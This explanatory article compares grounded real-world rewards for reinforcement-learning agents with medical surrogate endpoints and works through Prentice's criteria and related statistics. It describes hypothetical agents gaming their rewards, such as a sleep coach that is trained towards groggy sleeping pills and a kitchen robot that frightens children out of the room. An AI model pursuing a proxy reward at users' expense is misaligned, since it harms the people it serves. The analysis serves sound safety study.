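# Grounded real-world rewards as surrogate endpoints, and when they mislead

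## Rewards, surrogate endpoints and the difference between predicting and causing

A grounded reward is a training signal for an artificial agent that comes from measured consequences in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate after months of coaching, a pupil's exam mark or a shop's sales. The more familiar signal is a person's opinion of what the agent did, given before the results are known. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that medical researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. People use both because they can be measured quickly, while the outcome of interest is slow, rare or expensive to observe. Doctors have relied on surrogates for decades, sometimes harming patients as a result, and biostatisticians have developed methods for telling trustworthy surrogates from poor ones. Much of what they learned applies to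 grounded rewards, though not all of it unchanged.

### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and chooses an action using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a large neural network. It then receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Because the agent isn't told the right action, it has to try different ones, including some that look unpromising, to find out which work.

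Training aims at a total over time and not at the next reward alone. A common form of the total is

G = R₁ + dR₂ + d²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and d a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones. The choice of d sets the horizon, meaning how far ahead consequences count. With d at 0.9, a reward fifty steps further off counts for about half a per cent of its face value; with d at 0.99 it counts for about 60 per cent. A language tutor trained on a short horizon gets credit for tomorrow's quiz and almost none for what the pupil remembers next year.

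That sum contains only rewards, so whatever the designer wants has to be expressed in the reward. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture many of them and still lose the game.

For the language models behind chatbots, designers had no obvious number to use as a reward, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, however, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those preferences. Lambert (2025) describes the basic method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Engineers first train a model on good examples until it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text. People then compare answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind people preferred. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model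 scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective", which is why the last step needs restraints to keep the model from being optimized too far for the score. RLHF is now only one stage of training. Developers also use rewards from automatic checks where these exist, such as checks of whether a mathematical answer is correct.

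Most of what people want from an assistant has no such check. For these tasks, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes rewarding agents for measured consequences instead of ratings. A rater can judge a fitness plan by reading it, but a measured reward comes only after somebody has followed the plan for a few weeks, so a plan that looked odd on paper but worked can still earn a high reward. Like a rating, the measurement is still a stand-in for what the user wants, because somebody has to decide what to measure, and a lower resting heart rate is not the same as good health.

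### Trials and what they measure

Medical researchers find out what a drug does by randomly choosing which participants get it and comparing them with those who don't. If doctors or patients chose, the two groups might differ from the start. For example, sicker people might be more willing to try a new drug, which would make it look worse than it is. Random assignment removes such differences on average, including those nobody thought to record. Any gap between the groups at the end comes from the drug or from luck, and luck matters less as the trial grows. The average difference the drug causes is called its treatment effect. Software companies call the same kind of experiment an A/B test, in which chance decides whether a user sees version A or version B of a product.

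The researchers must also say in advance what they will compare. In medicine this is called the endpoint, a precisely defined variable with its own timing and method of assessment. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health, defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". A trial that measures such an outcome directly uses a true endpoint. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute that researchers expect to predict the benefit or harm but that does not measure it directly.

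*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) includes the example of a trial that measured the change in daytime blood pressure two months after randomisation as a surrogate for stroke, coronary heart disease, heart failure and death. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, in *A perspective on surrogate endpoints in controlled clinical trials*, list other surrogates, such as bone density for fractures and pressure inside the eye for loss of vision.

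The reason for accepting a surrogate endpoint is clearest when the outcome of interest is rare. Suppose an infection affects one newborn in a thousand, and a vaccine halves the risk. A trial with 10,000 babies in each group would expect about ten cases in one and five in the other, a difference that chance alone produces fairly often. *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* (Esteban, Patino and Ferreira, 2026) describes a real example. Several vaccines for pregnant women against group B streptococcus, a bacterium that can kill newborns, are in late development, but invasive disease is so uncommon that an ordinary efficacy trial would be huge and slow. A late-stage trial has therefore begun to explore approval based on safety and immune response, with a threshold level of antibodies as a possible predictor of protection. Antibodies can be measured in every participant who gives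 blood, whether or not any baby falls ill.

The other common reason for using a surrogate is that the true endpoint takes too long to observe. The companion guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, notes that prevention trials can run for years before enough people have a stroke or a heart attack. A shorter trial with fewer people costs less, and sometimes waiting for the true endpoint would be unethical. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45 per cent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues found that 17 to 78 per cent of trials had a surrogate as the primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition of a surrogate.

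Shorter, smaller trials can miss side effects even when the surrogate is good. A trial that stops after two months with a few hundred people has little chance of catching a rare side effect, or one that takes three years to appear.

### Predicting and causing

A measure can correlate closely with the true outcome and still be a poor surrogate for it, as an example from outside medicine shows.

In a hypothetical town, the restaurants with the longest queues tend to be the best. Someone counts the people waiting outside each restaurant at 7 pm, asks diners as they leave to score their meal out of ten, and finds that each extra person in the queue goes with an extra 0.2 points. A visitor who joins a long queue will usually eat well.

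Now an owner sees the same figures and tries to lengthen her queue. If she hires a better cook, the meals improve, word gets round, and the queue grows by five people. If she takes out a third of the tables, the queue also grows by five, but the food stays the same. If she sacks one of her two cooks, every table takes longer and the queue again grows by five, but the meals get worse. On the town's figures, five more people in the queue should mean one more point in all three cases.

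The figures are accurate, and a visitor can use them to judge from the queue how good the food is likely to be. But the owner wants to know what will happen to the food if she changes something, and the figures contain no information about that because nobody changed anything to collect them.

Biostatisticians have a compact notation for the same point. Molenberghs and colleagues write Z for the intervention (1 for those who get it, 0 for those who do not), S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint. In the simplest case three equations describe the data:

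S = μ_S + αZ + error

T = μ_T + βZ + error

T = μ + γS + error

The first μ in each line is a baseline. α is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and β is its effect on the true endpoint, which is what we want to know. The slope γ describes how T varies with S from person to person. In the restaurant example, γ was 0.2 and α was 5, and the owner mistakenly multiplied them to predict a β of 1. The actual β could be positive, zero or negative, depending on how she got the five extra people.

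A larger sample would not have helped her, because it would only have made her estimate of γ more precise, and the error lay elsewhere. Random assignment does not fix the calculation by itself either, because a trial randomises Z but not S. For example, researchers can randomly assign people to take a pill, but not to have a particular blood pressure. They can only assign things that change blood pressure, and those things may have other effects too.

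For this reason, the international guideline on trial statistics that Molenberghs and colleagues quote calls for two separate kinds of evidence, besides a plausible biological link. The surrogate should predict the clinical outcome in population studies, and treatment effects on the surrogate should correspond to effects on the outcome in trials. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group reserves the word "validated" for surrogates with strong clinical evidence of the second kind, and grades the rest as "reasonably likely" or "candidate". Blood pressure was validated through many trials, with a range of drugs, which found that lowering systolic pressure reduced strokes. Suppressing irregular heartbeats was a plausible surrogate without such trial evidence, and two of the drugs that did so raised mortality more than threefold.

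Even a validated surrogate is validated only for the setting in which researchers tested it. The FDA warns that some therapies improved a validated surrogate but proved useless or harmful in another setting, usually because they had other effects that the surrogate did not measure. The sacked cook is one such effect.

### From drugs to policies

The three letters fit the training of agents without much strain.

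| | In medicine | In training an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Z, the change | A drug against a placebo | A new policy against the old one |
| S, the quick measurement | Surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure | Reward signal, such as clicks or daily steps |
| T, the true outcome | Fewer strokes, longer life | What people want, such as lasting fitness or a purchase they do not regret |
| How to estimate the effect of Z | Randomised trial | A/B test |

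A company that rewards its shopping assistant for sales is in the same position as the owner. It may know that customers who buy more are also more satisfied, and that knowledge is a γ. But it needs to know the effect on satisfaction of whatever the new policy does to make them buy more.

The analogy with surrogate endpoints is imperfect. Medicine has an official definition of T, even if people argue about how to weigh pain against survival. No authority has defined what counts as benefit for a tutor or a shopping assistant, and two users may want different things. Some grounded rewards, however, are closer to T than most surrogates are. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group classes a patient's report of how bad a headache is as a direct assessment of a clinical outcome, so an agent that learns from such reports is learning from something closer to T than heart rate. People can misjudge or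 misreport how they feel, but those are errors in measuring T itself.

The most important difference is where Z comes from. A drug's chemistry stays the same throughout a trial, whatever happens to the surrogate. A trained policy results from a long series of adjustments, each of which the training procedure kept because it seemed likely to raise S. Drug development involves some selection too. Molenberghs and colleagues mention trial designs that drop treatments early if their effect on a surrogate looks too small. But those designs choose among a few candidates that chemists and doctors proposed for their own reasons, while training can work through an enormous number of small changes that no person proposed or looked at.

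Training selects for α without measuring β. If most of the available ways of raising S also raise T, this selection does no harm and probably does considerable good. If some of the easiest ways leave T unchanged or lower it, training is as likely to select them as the others, and more likely when they raise S more with less effort. Past validation offers limited reassurance because it covers only the interventions people had tried up to then, and a policy after another month of training is in effect a new intervention.

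The restaurant owner had three ideas and could think each of them through. If she instead tried a thousand small changes a week and kept whichever ones lengthened the queue, she would soon have a long queue and little idea why. Even if she ran a proper A/B test on the result, she couldn't tell from the number of people waiting whether the queue was longer because the cook was better or because a cook was missing.

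## How the proposal turns measurements of the world into a reward

David Silver and Richard Sutton argued for measured rewards in April 2025, in a chapter for a book from MIT Press. Silver had led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Sutton shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for developing the field's early algorithms. Their chapter is eight pages long and reports no new experiments. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years instead of one conversation at a time, to act directly on computers and instruments, and to reason in ways that need not imitate human thought. They also want the rewards to come from the world, and this part of the proposal raises the problem with surrogates.

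### The ceiling on human ratings

Silver and Sutton use the term "human prejudgement" for ratings that experts give before anyone has seen what an action leads to. If experts undervalue a strategy, they rate it low each time the agent tries it, so the agent learns to use it less, and more training doesn't correct this. Silver and Sutton call the result an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

*Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) describes AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked so odd that the expert commentators were sure it was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to winning the game. Experts rating the moves one by one might well have rated it badly. A later program, AlphaZero, learned from a reward that ignores such opinions. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021)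 gives this reward as 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

Human ratings probably limit an agent less than this suggests, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could produce. A reader can prefer one novel to another without being able to write either. Ratings hold an agent back when raters can't recognise a good action in advance, which is more likely with a six-month exercise plan than with a paragraph of prose.

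Go is also the easiest possible case for a measured reward. The player wants to win and the reward records wins, so the signal S and the true outcome T are the same. Resting heart rate is not the same as fitness, so an agent that found a brilliant and unexpected way to lower heart rate, comparable to AlphaGo's move 37, might help or harm the user.

Another reason Silver and Sutton want to move on from human judgement is that they think the supply of useful human data is running out. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton add that an agent trained a thousand years ago to match expert answers would have explained physics in theistic terms, and would have needed contact with the world to find out otherwise.

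### What counts as grounded

Silver and Sutton name signals that could serve as the reward for each of several goals. None of these signals covers its whole goal.

| Goal | Proposed signal | Something the signal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Better health or fitness | Resting heart rate, sleep duration, activity | Strength, injuries, how the person feels |
| Learning a language | Exam results | Whatever the exam doesn't test |
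| Less global warming | Carbon dioxide levels | Other greenhouse gases |
| A stronger material | Tensile strength or stiffness in a simulator | Cost, and any gap between simulator and laboratory |

The carbon dioxide example is also difficult because the level in the atmosphere depends on everybody's emissions and on natural swings from year to year. Even a very good idea from a science agent would hardly show up in the measurements for a long time. A signal can therefore be close to what people want and still provide almost no evidence of whether a particular action helped.

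Silver and Sutton list 23 kinds of quantity that could supply rewards, among them profit, sales, visits, likes, income, hunger, error rates and energy consumption. The list shows that an agent connected to the world will have plenty of signals to learn from, but it doesn't sort them by how close they are to anybody's benefit. Hunger and pain matter in themselves to the person who has them. Profit is close to what a shop's owner wants, but the customer may want something else.

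Some grounded signals come from people. A user can report whether a cake was tasty, how tired she felt after exercising or how much her head hurts. Silver and Sutton count these reports as grounded because each one measures an effect that the agent's action has already had on her. To the agent, she is part of the environment. Silver and Sutton compare the agent to a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience.

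Whether a person's opinion counts as a grounded signal therefore depends on when she gives it. Saying that a recipe looks delicious after reading it is prejudgement, while saying that the cake was dry after baking it is a grounded signal, although it is just as subjective.

Some signals, such as likes, are hard to classify. A user clicks "like" on a joke after it has had its effect, but he clicks "like" on advice about a dispute with his landlord before the landlord has done anything. Only the click on the joke measures a consequence the user cares about, though the two clicks look identical in a company's records. Silver and Sutton include likes in their list without drawing this distinction.

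### The two-level scheme

Silver and Sutton accept that an agent built to maximise one signal chosen by its designer would not be a general assistant that people could steer towards their own goals. They therefore sketch a scheme in which the reward depends on the user, though they allow that other approaches may work too.

They describe it in words, but it goes easily into symbols. A neural network, separate from the policy, computes the reward:

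R_t = f_w(H_t)

H_t is the record of interactions among the agent, the user and the world up to time t, including requests, replies and heart-rate readings. The network's adjustable weights are w, and R_t is a single number, or scalar. For "help me learn Spanish", the network might return the user's exam results, and for "improve my fitness", some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps.

The lower level of the scheme is ordinary reinforcement learning with that reward:

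π_w = the policy with the largest expected value of R₁ + dR₂ + d²R₃ + …

where d, as before, shrinks later rewards. The upper level adjusts the reward network:

choose w to make U(π_w) as large as possible

where U is the user's feedback, such as a satisfaction score, when the agent follows the policy π_w.

Feedback reaches the policy only indirectly. A change in w changes the reward, training on the new reward changes the policy, the new policy changes what happens to the user, and the user then gives different feedback. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. They don't say how to work out which change in w would raise U. This is hard because the answer depends on a policy the agent hasn't learned yet.

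The two-level scheme is meant to let a little human feedback direct a great deal of learning from measurements. Using satisfaction alone as the reward could leave the agent with too little feedback, because a user may answer a question about satisfaction only once a month, while her watch produces readings all day. Silver and colleagues had argued in 2021 that an agent learning from a long stream of experience needs signals along the way.

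In a footnote, Silver and Sutton write that user feedback can also be seen as the agent's one overall objective, with the computed reward as a means of reaching it. In the language of trials, R is then a surrogate for U. But U is itself a surrogate, since people can be satisfied with a coach who isn't making them fitter.

### One cycle of "improve my fitness"

Suppose a fifty-year-old woman gets out of breath on hills and asks her assistant to improve her fitness. To turn this request into numbers, the reward network selects heart rate, sleep and steps (choice 1). Her watch records all three, but it doesn't record whether she has to stop halfway up a hill, which is what she had in mind.

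Each signal then needs a definition (choice 2). Resting heart rate could be the average during sleep, the lowest five minutes of the day or a reading on waking. A watch that counts steps from arm swings will barely register an hour on an exercise bike. Nights when she leaves the watch on its charger also need a rule (choice 3), because skipping them can give a different result from filling them in with her average.

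Next the network combines the signals (choice 4). Suppose it gives one point for each beat per minute off her resting heart rate, two for each extra hour of sleep and one for each extra thousand steps a day. The agent tries a month of daily walks. Her heart rate falls by two beats, her sleep stays the same and she takes 3,000 more steps a day, which makes 5 points. A month on an exercise bike lowers her heart rate by four beats and adds a quarter of an hour's sleep but no steps. That makes 4.5 points, so training favours the walks.

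In practice, two months of data from one user would not be enough to tell a half-point gap from chance, and exercise in the first month would also improve the results in the second. A real agent would have to learn from many users and would need a horizon (choice 5) long enough for plans whose benefits take half a year to appear.

The user's feedback comes in at the upper level. At the end of each month, the assistant asks her to rate her satisfaction from 1 to 5 (choice 6). She gives the walks a 2, because she still has to stop on hills, and the bike a 4. The scheme then adjusts the reward network, and the designers again decide how strongly it reacts to these two ratings (choice 7). If it halves the points for steps, the walks score 3.5 and the bike still scores 4.5, so training switches to the bike.

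Here the feedback has corrected the reward, much as Silver and Sutton hope. It might have had the opposite effect if the assistant had asked her right after each session, because cycling left her hot and cross while she enjoyed walking.

Before any feedback arrives, the reward network also needs a starting idea of fitness, which has to come from its designers or from what people have written about fitness. The scheme therefore still involves a good deal of prejudgement. Although people no longer have to judge the exercise plan before anyone has tried it, someone still has to decide in advance that heart rate, sleep and steps are the right things to measure.

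### The authors' own caveats

Silver and Sutton regard the adjustable reward as a safety benefit. Their example is the thought experiment about an agent that maximises paperclips until it has used up the Earth's resources. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that, much as people set goals for each other and revise them when they notice somebody gaming the system. They claim only that trial and error can "often" correct a bad reward gradually, and they write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Critics doubt that such feedback can be relied on to repair a bad reward.

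They also admit that some risks will grow. An agent that acts by itself over long periods gives people fewer chances to step in, so it needs to be more trustworthy. Agents that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret.

They cite two more advantages to weigh against this. An agent that learns from experience could notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour. And because experiments in the physical world take time, the need to learn from them may limit how fast AI improves itself. But the same delay also slows corrections to the reward. If a health agent's advice causes harm that takes five years to appear, people won't complain about it until then.

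### The hypothesis behind the proposal

The idea that one reward could produce a broadly capable agent comes from "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by Silver, Sutton, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need to handle dishes, predict mess from conversation and encourage young children to make less mess.

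Silver and colleagues think many different rewards would lead to similar abilities, so the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". If they are right, an agent's ability is no evidence that its reward was a good one. For example, a robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean could score well by teaching the children to tidy up or by frightening them out of the room.

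Sutton's older "reward hypothesis" is a different claim, that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single-number reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to be true.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to combining several goals into one number. If the reward is a weighted sum of the goals, some compromises can never get the highest reward. Suppose one plan scores 10 for stamina and 0 for sleep, a second scores 0 for stamina and 10 for sleep, and a third scores 4 for both. With a weight of p on stamina and 1 − p on sleep, their rewards are 10p, 10(1 − p) and 4. Whatever p is, one of the first two plans gets at least 5, so the agent never chooses the balanced plan, even if every user would prefer it.

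The 2025 scheme can avoid this problem, because a neural network needn't compute a weighted sum. If it returned the lower of the two scores, the balanced plan would win by 4 to 0. Strict priorities are harder to handle. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent some rankings in which one goal always comes first, such as those of a user who would accept no extra risk of injury for any gain in stamina. They also argue that an agent that sees only the combined reward has little information to help it adapt when the user's goals change, while one that learns about each signal separately can adapt almost at once. They would keep the rewards separate, partly because they think a single number makes unsafe behaviour more likely.

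### What Silver and Sutton have done since

Sutton made the proposal the subject of his first large public talk after the Turing Award, recorded at a Canadian conference and available online as Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Silver discussed its limits that September at a meeting in Heidelberg. According to *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025), Silver recommended reinforcement learning for areas "where mistakes are small" and the system can learn from them to avoid big ones. The particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that an agent could in principle learn to control the magnets that steer protons round the Large Hadron Collider, but that one error would melt the beam pipe. Her fellow panellist Kyle Cranmer added that trial and error works well when experiments are fast and almost free, which physical experiments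 are not.

Silver's recommendation is harder to apply to a health coach. A day of bad advice is usually a small mistake, but a year of it may be a large one, and the agent can learn from small mistakes only if they show up in its signals.

In January 2026 news came out that Silver had left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised it. According to the notice, the company aims to create a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google would supply the computing infrastructure. Kahn (2026) found in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*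 that by September six senior recruits had joined with the title of cofounder, four of them former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's.

The company plans to start with simulations rather than real-world measurements such as heart rates and exam results. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver said that agents placed in these simulations can learn to achieve goals and work together. He was reluctant to describe the simulations, but said they would let researchers watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones, before it acts in the world.

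Simulations meet Cranmer's objection, since mistakes in them do little damage and hurt nobody. But Silver and Sutton themselves wrote in 2025 that earlier agents trained in simulators never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. A simulation can also leave out the things that make a surrogate fail. For instance, if an agent practised its health advice on simulated patients, they would show only the side effects that the simulation could produce.

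## Testing a signal within one experiment: the Prentice criteria

Suppose a company tries a new policy on a random half of its users and waits long enough to measure both the signal S and the true outcome T. It can then check whether the signal alone would have led it to the right conclusion. The standard way to do this goes back to an article by the biostatistician Ross Prentice, who was responding to three papers on surrogates for cancer, heart disease and eye disease. Those papers mostly called for a measurement with a close statistical relation to the true endpoint, and Prentice proposed a stricter requirement.

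### The definition and the four criteria

A statistical test of a treatment starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the treatment makes no difference. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of "no effect on S" is also a valid test of "no effect on T". In symbols, with f for a probability distribution and a vertical bar for "given":

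f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

The left side means that the signal has the same distribution whichever policy people get, and the right side means the same for the true outcome. One experiment can't establish this, because it provides only one comparison on each side, and chance can spoil either. Prentice therefore looked for conditions that researchers could check on data about individuals. Later statisticians usually list four:

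- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S). The policy changes the signal.
- f(T | Z) ≠ f(T). The policy changes the true outcome.
- f(T | S) ≠ f(T). The signal carries some information about the outcome.
- f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S). Once we know someone's signal, knowing which policy she had tells us nothing more about her outcome.

The last of these is the central criterion. To see why it means that the signal captures everything the policy does to the outcome, take the simplest case, where S and T are each either good (1) or bad (0). Whatever the policy, the share of people with a good outcome is an average over those with a good signal and those with a bad one. If the central criterion holds, that average is

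P(T = 1 | Z) = P(T = 1 | S = 0) + [P(T = 1 | S = 1) − P(T = 1 | S = 0)] × P(S = 1 | Z)

Z appears only in the final term, the share of people with a good signal, so the policy can affect the outcome only by changing that share.

Prentice's main example shows how hard this is to satisfy. Breast-screening trials take years because researchers have to wait for deaths, so he considered using diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead, for instance a tumour of at least two centimetres that had spread to some lymph nodes. Among women without such a diagnosis, screening must make no difference to the death rate, so the category has to be wide enough to include nearly all dangerous cancers. But it must also be narrow enough that screening makes no difference to the death rate among women who do have the diagnosis.

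### Two policies that raise the signal equally

A hypothetical assistant coaches people to sleep better. The signal is positive if a user's watch records at least seven hours of sleep a night, and the true outcome is whether she feels well three months later. One new policy gets people to go to bed earlier, and another gets them to take sleeping pills, which leave many of them groggy.

| | Old policy | Earlier bedtimes | Sleeping pills |
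|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a good signal | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Feel well, among those with a good signal | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Feel well, among those with a bad signal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Feel well, all users | 62% | 71% | 57% |

The bottom row follows from the others. Under the old policy, for example, it is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%.

Each new policy gives a good signal to 30 more of every 100 users. If those 30 are typical of bad sleepers, about 15 of them would have felt well anyway. With earlier bedtimes, 24 of them feel well, so overall wellbeing rises by 9 points. With pills, if the 40 users who already slept well are unaffected, only 10 of the 30 feel well, and overall wellbeing falls by 5 points.

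Now suppose the company has tested only earlier bedtimes. The signal passes all four criteria, including the central one, because 80% of good sleepers and 50% of bad sleepers feel well under both policies. The company adopts sleep as its reward, and further training then produces the pill policy. The company predicts from the signal that 71% of users will feel well, but only 57% do.

A bigger test of earlier bedtimes would not have helped, because the assistant didn't lead anyone in that test to take pills. The company could have discovered the problem only by measuring wellbeing under the pill policy, and the signal was supposed to make that measurement unnecessary.

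Under Prentice's definition, a measurement is a surrogate only for the particular treatments being compared. For example, records of how much people smoke could help to compare educational programmes meant to prevent lung cancer, but would be useless for testing a pill meant to prevent the disease.

### Where the definition and the criteria part

Statisticians often say the definition and the criteria are equivalent when S and T are binary, and only then. With a binary signal, the equation above implies that the change in T equals the change in S multiplied by the gap in outcomes between people with good and bad signals. In the bedtime example, that is 30 points × 0.3 = 9 points. As long as the gap isn't zero, T changes if and only if S does, so a signal that meets the criteria also meets the definition.

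When a signal has three levels, a treatment can change it in ways that cancel out, with no net effect on T. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) describes an invented trial in which the chance that T = 1 is 20% at the low level of the signal, 50% at the middle level and 80% at the high level, whichever treatment people get. In one group, 10% of people are at the low level, 60% at the middle and 30% at the high. In the other, the shares are 30%, 20% and 50%. The central criterion holds, S predicts T well, and the treatment clearly changes S, but T = 1 for 56% of people in both groups.

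Prentice excluded such cases with an extra assumption, which he expected to be harmless most of the time. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but steps and heart rate have many levels, and a policy could easily raise them for some users and lower them for others in a way that changes the signal a lot and the outcome very little.

The equivalence is not exact, even for binary signals. The sleeping-pill policy changes both S and T, so both null hypotheses are false and the comparison satisfies the definition, but it fails the central criterion. This is possible because the definition depends only on whether there is an effect, not on its direction.

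For continuous measurements, the definition and the central criterion require different things. *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* (Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2004) shows that if S and T are normally distributed, the definition requires a perfect correlation between them among people on the same treatment. The central criterion instead requires that β, the effect on T, equal α, the effect on S, multiplied by the slope of T on S within each group.

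Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, points out that the central criterion by itself ensures that an effect on T comes with an effect on S, but not the reverse. The reverse matters for a trained agent, because training produces the effect on S and the company wants to infer an effect on T.

### The proportion of the effect explained

To check the central criterion, researchers usually fit an equation such as

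T = μ + β_S Z + γ_Z S + error

and test whether β_S, the effect of the treatment that remains after adjusting for the signal, is zero. If it differs significantly from zero, the signal has missed something. If it doesn't, there may be nothing left to find, or the experiment may have been too small to find it. Small experiments rarely find anything, so a signal is most likely to pass this test when the evidence is weakest.

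Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, illustrate the problem using a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In the trial, 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol received the drug or a placebo and were followed for an average of 7.4 years. About 8.8% of the placebo group and 6.9% of the drug group had a heart attack or died of heart disease. Measured in log odds, a standard scale for comparing such percentages, the drug's effect was −0.261. After adjustment for cholesterol a year into the trial, the effect was −0.131 and no longer statistically significant.

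Cholesterol therefore passes the usual test. But the standard error of the adjusted effect, a measure of its uncertainty due to chance, was 0.134. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.39 and 0.13, a range that includes both zero and the full original effect. Freedman and colleagues conclude only that the data are consistent with the criterion, which they call a rather weak form of validation. A separate test did show that cholesterol explained at least part of the effect.

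They therefore suggest estimating how much of the effect the surrogate explains:

PE = 1 − β_S / β

β is the effect of the treatment on T before adjustment. A PE of 1 means that nothing is left after adjustment, and a PE of 0 means that adjustment made no difference. For cholesterol it is 1 − 0.131/0.261, or about 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 591%.

Intervals get this wide because β is in the denominator and trials seldom estimate it precisely. Suppose a surrogate explains the whole treatment effect. Freedman and colleagues calculated that a trial whose treatment effect is twice its standard error, roughly the threshold for significance, has at most a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains more than half of the effect. When the effect is four times its standard error, the chance can reach 92%, but that takes about four times as many participants. Few prevention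 trials are that large. A company with millions of users could run a large enough trial if it measured the true outcome for enough of them.

Larger samples don't remove every difficulty. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) used the time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival in two large ovarian cancer trials. The treatment effect was 0.149 before adjusting for the surrogate and −0.051 after, so the estimated proportion of the effect explained by the surrogate was 134%, which has no obvious meaning because it is more than 100%.

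PE also depends on the scale. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, the same data give a PE of 50% on the log-odds scale and 73% on another reasonable scale. Measurement noise also makes a signal look like a worse surrogate than it is. Cholesterol varies a good deal within the same person, so adjusting for a single reading removes only part of its influence. A watch that often mismeasures sleep would have the same problem.

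Under the sleeping-pill policy, wellbeing is 20 points lower than under the old policy among good sleepers and unchanged among bad sleepers. No single value of β_S describes both groups, so PE has no single value either. Freedman and colleagues would test for this kind of difference first and stop there if they found it.

### Relative effect and adjusted association

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing PE with two quantities. The relative effect is

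RE = β / α

or the effect on the true outcome divided by the effect on the signal. It works like an exchange rate. For earlier bedtimes it is 9/30 = 0.3, so each extra point on the signal brought 0.3 points of wellbeing. The adjusted association measures how closely S and T go together among people who had the same treatment. For continuous measurements it is a correlation, written ρ_Z.

They tried both on a trial of interferon for an eye disease that gradually destroys sight. The signal was losing at least two lines on a reading chart within six months, and the true endpoint was losing at least three within a year. The drug did harm, with 54% of patients on interferon reaching the true endpoint, against 38% on placebo.

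Early sight loss passed the usual test of the central criterion. Among patients without it, 9 of 65 on placebo and 9 of 40 on interferon went on to lose three lines of vision. Among patients with it, 30 of 38 on placebo and 38 of 47 on interferon did. The differences between treatments were not significant. But the estimated PE was only 45%, with an interval from −30% to 435%.

The relative effect, calculated on log odds, was 0.94, so interferon's estimated harm was almost the same on both measures, but the interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. The adjusted association was much clearer. Among patients on the same treatment, those with early sight loss had about 18 times the odds of reaching the true endpoint, with an interval from 9 to 39. Every patient adds evidence about this association, while the relative effect depends on differences between the two treatment groups. With ten times as many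 patients and the same percentages, the interval for the relative effect would have run from 0.73 to 1.20.

The two quantities also reveal what is wrong with PE. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, show that for normally distributed measurements

PE = λ × ρ_Z / RE

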